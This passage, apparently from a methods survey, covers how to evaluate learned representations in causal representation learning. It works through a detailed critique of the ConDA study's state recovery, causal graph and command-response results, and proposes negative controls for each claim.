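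Partial labels can show that a labelled attribute is missing or that a code mixes two labelled attributes, but not that a code is free of unlabelled attributes or that the readout has found everything in the scene. Broad labels have a similar limit. The "attribute" questions that Singh and colleagues used cover both an object's properties and its position, so a good score on them could hide poor information about position.

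A modest number of labels is often enough. If a code has a correlation of 0.8 with an attribute, 200 independent images measure it with a standard error of about 0.025. Estermann and colleagues used 1,000 labelled images, about 0.14% of their data set, to guide training, and got clearly better models than when they used the same number of labels to pick the best of a set of already trained models. Labels used to guide training cannot also provide the final score, so the evaluator should set some aside.

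It is better to choose which attributes to label by how the model will be used than by how easy they are to see. Separate runs are most likely to agree on the easy-to-see attributes anyway, so if only those were labelled, neither the labels nor the comparison between runs would test the less obvious variables.

### Choosing a test

1. If a simulator can render similar scenes, score the model there with known factors first. Then use the tests below to check whether the result carries over to real images.
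2. If any attributes have labels, score each one separately, with the null and raw-feature controls. If even a flexible probe cannot predict an attribute from the readout, reject the claim for that attribute.
3. Train at least five runs from different starting weights and measure their agreement up to the equivalence class claimed. If single codes disagree, check whether blocks of codes agree, and limit the claim to those blocks. If principal components or untrained readouts agree just as well, disregard the result.
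4. If the model will meet new combinations, or if attributes are strongly correlated in the training data, hold out some pairings and retrain. Where there are no labels, recombine slots and encode them again.
5. If a variable has no labels but passes the agreement and combination tests, call it reproducible. Before giving it a name, label a small sample of images for the property it seems to track and for the likeliest alternatives.

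## A complete evaluation: physical state read from a frozen video model

Sandilya and colleagues tested whether a small map on top of a frozen video model can recover the physical state of a simulated system. They scored the codes against the true state, reconstructed which variables affect which, and predicted how a robot responds to new commands. Most of the tests described so far apply to this study.

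### From video frames to state variables

The method is ConDA, short for contrastive diffusion alignment. Sandilya, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Diffusion Alignment*, introduced it as a way to control generated videos. The 2026 study uses it to recover a state:

1. Train a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in small steps, on the videos. Then freeze it.
2. Compress each frame with the image encoder from Stable Diffusion and run the diffusion model backwards for eight steps. This gives a latent $x_t$, an array of numbers from which the model can regenerate the frame.
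3. Train a small map $h$ that turns the latent into a short code, $z_t = h(x_t)$.
4. Compare the codes with the true state $s_t$, which the simulator recorded.

The backbone is "pretrained" only in that it was trained before the map. Its training videos showed the same system, so the results are weak evidence about general-purpose video models.

The map learns from auxiliary variables $u_t$, which are facts recorded about each frame, such as the time. Contrastive training gives frames with similar auxiliary values similar codes and pushes other codes apart. Training minimises a loss averaged over all frames. For frame $i$, a typical loss is

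$$\ell_i = \log \sum_{a \in A_i} e^{\text{sim}(z_i, z_a)/\tau} \;-\; \log \sum_{p \in P_i} e^{\text{sim}(z_i, z_p)/\tau},$$

where $\text{sim}$ measures how similar two codes are, $P_i$ contains the frames whose auxiliary values are close to those of frame $i$, $A_i$ contains all the frames in the comparison, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes similar from dissimilar codes. The researchers tried three versions of the map. Time-contrastive learning (TCL) uses the way the data's statistics change over time, generalized contrastive learning (GCL) uses other auxiliary variables too, and CEBRA is a similar method from neuroscience.

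| System | Videos | True state | Auxiliary variables or commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling object | 5,000 | 6 variables: position and velocity along three axes | Gravity and time |
| Robot arm | 2,700 | 25 variables: positions and velocities of the joints and gripper, position and orientation of the hand | Time, object position and object velocity |
| Walking robot | 5,000 | 6 variables: forward speed, sideways speed, turning rate, trunk height, roll and pitch | Commands for forward speed, sideways speed and turning |

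The first two sets come from CausalVerse. The researchers held out a fifth of the videos for testing and trained every method with five random seeds.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem guarantees coordinate-wise recovery, the equivalence class in which each code is a separate invertible function of one variable. It needs several assumptions:

- Every state produces its own latent, so $x_t = g(s_t)$ with $g$ smooth and one-to-one.
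- The next state depends only on the current state and the auxiliary variables.
- Given those, the variables' next values vary independently of each other and follow distributions from the exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussian.
- The auxiliary variables change these distributions in enough different ways.
- The training finds the best possible solution, and the researcher carries out any further unmixing that the contrastive method requires.

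The test systems do not meet all of these conditions. ConDA encodes frames one at a time, and a single frame of an object in mid-air does not show how fast it is falling, so different states can produce the same latent. The equations for the falling object contain no noise, so its current state fully determines its next values. The robot arm's joint angles determine the hand's position, so some of the 25 variables are redundant, as in the electrical circuit.

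The unmixing condition may matter most. The original form of TCL recovers functions of the variables only up to a linear mixture, which a separate step has to undo. Sandilya and colleagues do not describe such a step, but they warn that the codes may contain mixtures or blocks of variables when the assumptions hold only approximately, and that the theorem does not cover CEBRA.

### Information without separate coordinates

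| Method | Falling object: MCC | R² | Robot arm: MCC | R² | Walking robot: MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConDA with TCL | 0.694 | 0.998 | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.628 | 1.000 |
| iVAE | 0.714 | 0.998 | 0.678 | 1.000 | 0.626 | 1.000 |
| ConDA with CEBRA | 0.538 | 0.759 | 0.587 | 0.753 | 0.493 | 0.695 |
| CaRiNG | 0.129 | 0.497 | 0.509 | 0.749 | 0.075 | 0.323 |

For TCL, a nonlinear probe can predict the state almost perfectly from the whole code, but single coordinates do not correspond to single physical quantities. The MCC of 0.694 for the falling object is hardly any evidence that the codes separate the variables. If the six codes were a random rotation of six independent variables with equal variance, each variable's best match would have an average correlation of about 0.70, and MCC would be slightly lower. A falling object's position and velocity are also related, which tends to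 raise MCC further. The robot arm's 0.679 looks better because a random rotation of 25 independent variables would score below 0.46, but the arm's variables are far from independent.

The R² values also need an explanation, since the state includes velocities that no single frame shows. The velocities may have come from the auxiliary variables, which were gravity and time, because the speed of an object falling from rest is gravity multiplied by time. In *Contrastive Diffusion Alignment*, both the diffusion model and the map received the auxiliary variables as inputs. If the later study kept that design for either of them, a probe could have read the speed from those inputs rather than from the video.

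Sandilya and colleagues describe their R² results as block-wise recovery. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) gives the usual definition. The variables are divided into blocks $B_1, \dots, B_K$, and each block of codes must be an invertible function of one block of true variables:

$$z_{B_k} = \Psi_k\big(s_{B_{\pi(k)}}\big).$$

To test block-wise recovery, we have to train the probe to predict a block of variables from its matching block of codes alone, which is how Chen and colleagues define the score for CausalVerse. Sandilya and colleagues instead gave the probe the whole code. Their result supports block-wise recovery only if the entire state counts as one block, and any code that preserves all the information about the state meets that standard.

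Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, show how much this choice can matter. They trained models on videos of a simulated robot arm with six joints and reserved some of the codes for the joint angles. One model learned only to reconstruct its input. Another also had a penalty that discouraged differences between recording conditions from appearing outside the reserved block. With 32 codes, the R² for the joint angles was:

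| Training | From the compressed image features | From the whole code | From the reserved block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| With the block penalty | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

An evaluator who looked only at the whole code would prefer the first model, although its reserved block contains little of what it should. The comparison also shows that the penalty removed some information that the features had contained. It does not show whether the block excludes other information, so a full test would also try to predict unrelated variables from the block.

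### What the comparison with iVAE shows

iVAE, a variational autoencoder whose codes have a distribution that depends on the auxiliary variables, does about as well as TCL on all three systems. This weakens any claim that ConDA's objective is responsible for the high scores. If iVAE worked directly from the frames, a frozen diffusion backbone is not necessary for these results. If it worked from the same latents, the comparison shows only that two readouts extract about the same information from them.

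Sandilya and colleagues aim to add readable coordinates to a model that can already generate video, so matching iVAE without changing that model would be a reasonable success. They do not claim that diffusion latents are better for recovering states.

The test setup seems to matter more than the choice between the two methods. Chen and colleagues earlier reported an MCC of 0.19 and an R² of 0.62 for iVAE on the same robot-arm scene, and 0.22 and 0.62 for TCL. Both methods scored much higher in the later study. The two studies compute R² differently and may also use different auxiliary variables and lists of state variables, so the improvement is not evidence for the diffusion backbone.

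### What the causal graph scores can show

The study also reconstructs a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second in the next frame. The falling object's graph has nine arrows. Six connect each position and each velocity to its own next value, and three connect each velocity to the next position along the same axis.

For the falling object and the robot arm, the researchers first align the codes with the known state variables, then use sparse linear regression to look for variables that predict how each state variable changes. They insert all the self-arrows and take the number of other parents (direct causes) from the reference graph. For the falling object, this leaves one parent to choose for each of the three positions, from five candidates.

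F1 combines the share of predicted arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found. Accuracy is the share of all possible arrows, present or absent, that the graph gets right. AUPRC measures how well a method ranks the arrows, without a fixed cut-off. The first two rows below are calculated baselines that use no video:

| Graph | Falling object: F1 | Accuracy | AUPRC | Robot arm: F1 | Accuracy | AUPRC |
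|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-arrows only | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.877 | 0.989 | 0.792 |
| Self-arrows and random parents | 0.73 | 0.87 | – | 0.79 | 0.979 | – |
| CaRiNG | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.743 | 0.874 | 0.988 | 0.786 |
| IDOL | 0.733 | 0.866 | 0.618 | 0.877 | 0.988 | 0.792 |
| ConDA with TCL | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.917 | 0.992 | 0.875 |
| iVAE | 0.977 | 0.988 | 0.983 | 0.934 | 0.993 | 0.898 |

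CaRiNG, with an MCC of 0.129, gets the same F1 on the falling object as a graph that contains only the self-arrows. Its score corresponds to 6 correct choices out of 15 over the five runs. Guessing would get 3 right on average, and 6 or more about 6% of the time. TCL got all 15 right and iVAE got 14. Guessing would get all three parents right in only one run out of 125, so luck does not explain how TCL did so in all five.

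The robot arm's true graph has 32 of the 625 possible arrows, and 25 of those are self-arrows. Every method exceeds 98% accuracy, but so does a graph with only the self-arrows. IDOL's scores match that graph's on all three measures, apart from rounding, so it probably found none of the seven other arrows. Judging by their scores, TCL found between two and three of the seven per run, and iVAE found between three and four.

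Even a perfect graph would not show that the codes separate the variables, because the alignment step can undo the mixing. Take one axis with position $p$ and velocity $v$, and ignore gravity. After one unit of time, the position is $p+v$ and the velocity is still $v$, which gives three arrows. If the codes are $a = p+v$ and $b = p-v$, they change according to

$$a' = 1.5a - 0.5b, \qquad b' = 0.5a + 0.5b.$$

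Each code now depends on both, so the graph of the codes has four arrows. Aligning $a$ and $b$ with the known position and velocity restores the three correct arrows. TCL's exact graph therefore confirms that its codes contain accurate information about the state, which R² had already measured.

The robot arm's reference graph is also questionable. It has arrows from the joints' velocities to their positions, but none from the gripper's velocities to its positions. A method that correctly found the missing arrows would lose points.

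*Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?* (Petersen, 2025) proposes negative controls as a standard baseline for causal discovery. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) shows how to run one. For each simulated data set, the researchers draw a random graph with as many arrows as the estimated graph, then record how often the random graph is at least as close to the true graph as the estimated one. For ConDA, the random graphs should also include the self-arrows and match the supplied numbers of parents. Otherwise the random graphs would score far too low, and even IDOL would look successful.

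### Changing the walking robot's commands

The researchers used the walking robot to test how the system responds to outside control. They restarted the simulator from the same point in 100 recorded walks, changed one velocity command, and compared the next second with what happened when all commands were zero. To make the prediction, they converted the codes into estimates of the physical state, then ran a second network forward for 25 steps. This network had been trained to predict the next state from the current state and the commands.

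The table shows the average change in the robot's speed in the commanded direction. A relative error of 0 is perfect, and a model that always predicted no effect would have an error of 1. The last column is calculated from the reported errors of a network trained on the true states.

| Change in command | Simulator, first step | Prediction | Simulator, after 1 s | Prediction | Relative error | Error using true states |
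|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, +0.25 | 0.0273 | 0.0025 | 0.0461 | 0.0281 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Forward, −0.25 | −0.0063 | −0.0021 | −0.0129 | −0.0042 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| Sideways, +0.17 | 0.0060 | 0.0014 | 0.0084 | 0.0107 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Sideways, −0.17 | −0.0005 | −0.0022 | −0.0049 | −0.0014 | 0.40 | 0.59 |

The predicted direction was right in all four cases, but the early response was usually much too weak. For the increase in forward speed, the first predicted step showed only 9% of the true effect. Using the true states reduced the error considerably for forward commands, so the codes or their conversion probably caused part of that error. For sideways commands, using the true states made little difference or increased the error, but those effects were also very small.

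The network can easily get the directions right because it receives the command directly. If it learned only that forward commands raise forward speed, it would get every sign right without any information from the video. Averaging over 100 walks can also hide large errors in individual walks.

The researchers changed an external command and never edited a recovered variable, so the test shows how well the state estimates support prediction under different commands. It does not show that changing the code for forward speed would change the robot's speed in a generated video.

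### Controls for each claim

| Claim | Control | Result that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The codes read the state from the video | Predict the state from the auxiliary variables alone, using different videos to fit and test the probes | The codes predict much better |
| Each code holds one variable | Compute MCC for random rotations of the codes, and again after a linear unmixing step | The original codes clearly beat the rotations, or do so after unmixing |
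| Each block holds its own variables | Predict every block of variables from every block of codes | R² is high for matching blocks and low for the others |
| The diffusion model contributes | Train the same map on Stable Diffusion's encoder output, without the diffusion steps | The diffusion latents give higher scores |
| The codes reveal the causal graph | Build the graph from the codes without alignment, estimate the number of parents, and score only arrows between different variables | The graph clearly beats random graphs |
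| The codes help predict responses | Shuffle the state estimates between walks but keep the commands | The error rises |
| Editing a code controls its variable | Edit the code, generate new frames, and compare them with a simulation of the same change | The intended variable changes by the right amount, and unrelated ones stay the same |

The original version of ConDA allows the last control because it can turn edited codes back into images. It finds training frames with codes close to the edited one and combines their latents into a new latent, from which the diffusion model generates a frame. An edit can therefore fail if it creates a combination that never occurs in training, such as a high position with a high speed for an object that always falls from rest, because the nearest training frames would differ in other variables too. The evaluator should also keep the auxiliary variables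 fixed during the edit, since the diffusion model receives them as input and changing them could alter the image.

### When a recovered block is enough

Whether a block is enough depends on which variables a user needs to change or inspect separately. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup left without moving a nearby knife. If a code mixes the two positions, a correction meant for the cup can also shift the knife. A block that contained both positions could meet the formal definition and still be unsuitable for the task. Separate blocks for the cup and the knife would let a user replace the cup's whole description, even if nobody could interpret the numbers inside its block.

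Zaghw and colleagues prove a guarantee for invertible changes within blocks, and it extends only to reordering. Any other change breaks at least one causal abstraction built on the blocks. For example, suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1. The first code is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ, and the second is $x_2$. To set $x_1$ to 0, a user has to copy the second code into the first, so the right edit depends on the current value of $x_2$.

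The proof assumes that the blocks and their meanings are already known, and it covers deterministic models and edits to complete blocks. Within those limits, a block supports prediction from all its codes, replacement of the whole block, and claims about how blocks affect each other, but not claims about which variables inside a block affect which others.

Sometimes a block of variables is also the most that the data can identify. Acartürk and colleagues prove that a block can be recovered even if every intervention affects several of its variables. The theorem requires that no variable outside the block influences one inside it, and that the interventions together shift the distribution in as many independent directions as the block has variables. It also assumes independent samples and a known number of variables, neither of which held in their video experiment.

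For the falling object, a natural choice would be three blocks, each with the position and velocity along one axis, since each axis evolves separately. If each block of codes predicted only its own axis, a user could replace the motion along one axis without changing the others. The published scores do not show whether ConDA's codes divide this way.

A user who needs individual variables can try to separate them after training. The method of Zheng and colleagues applies when the codes are a linear mixture of the variables. It searches for the rotation in which each code affects as few parts of the observation as possible. In their experiments, this raised MCC but left R² unchanged, and in tests on images it did about as well as a rotation fitted with the true labels. Their theorem requires that no two variables affect exactly the same parts of the observation. The three velocities of a falling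 object don't meet this condition in a single frame, because none of them affects the image. A version of ConDA that encoded pairs of frames would at least make the velocities visible.
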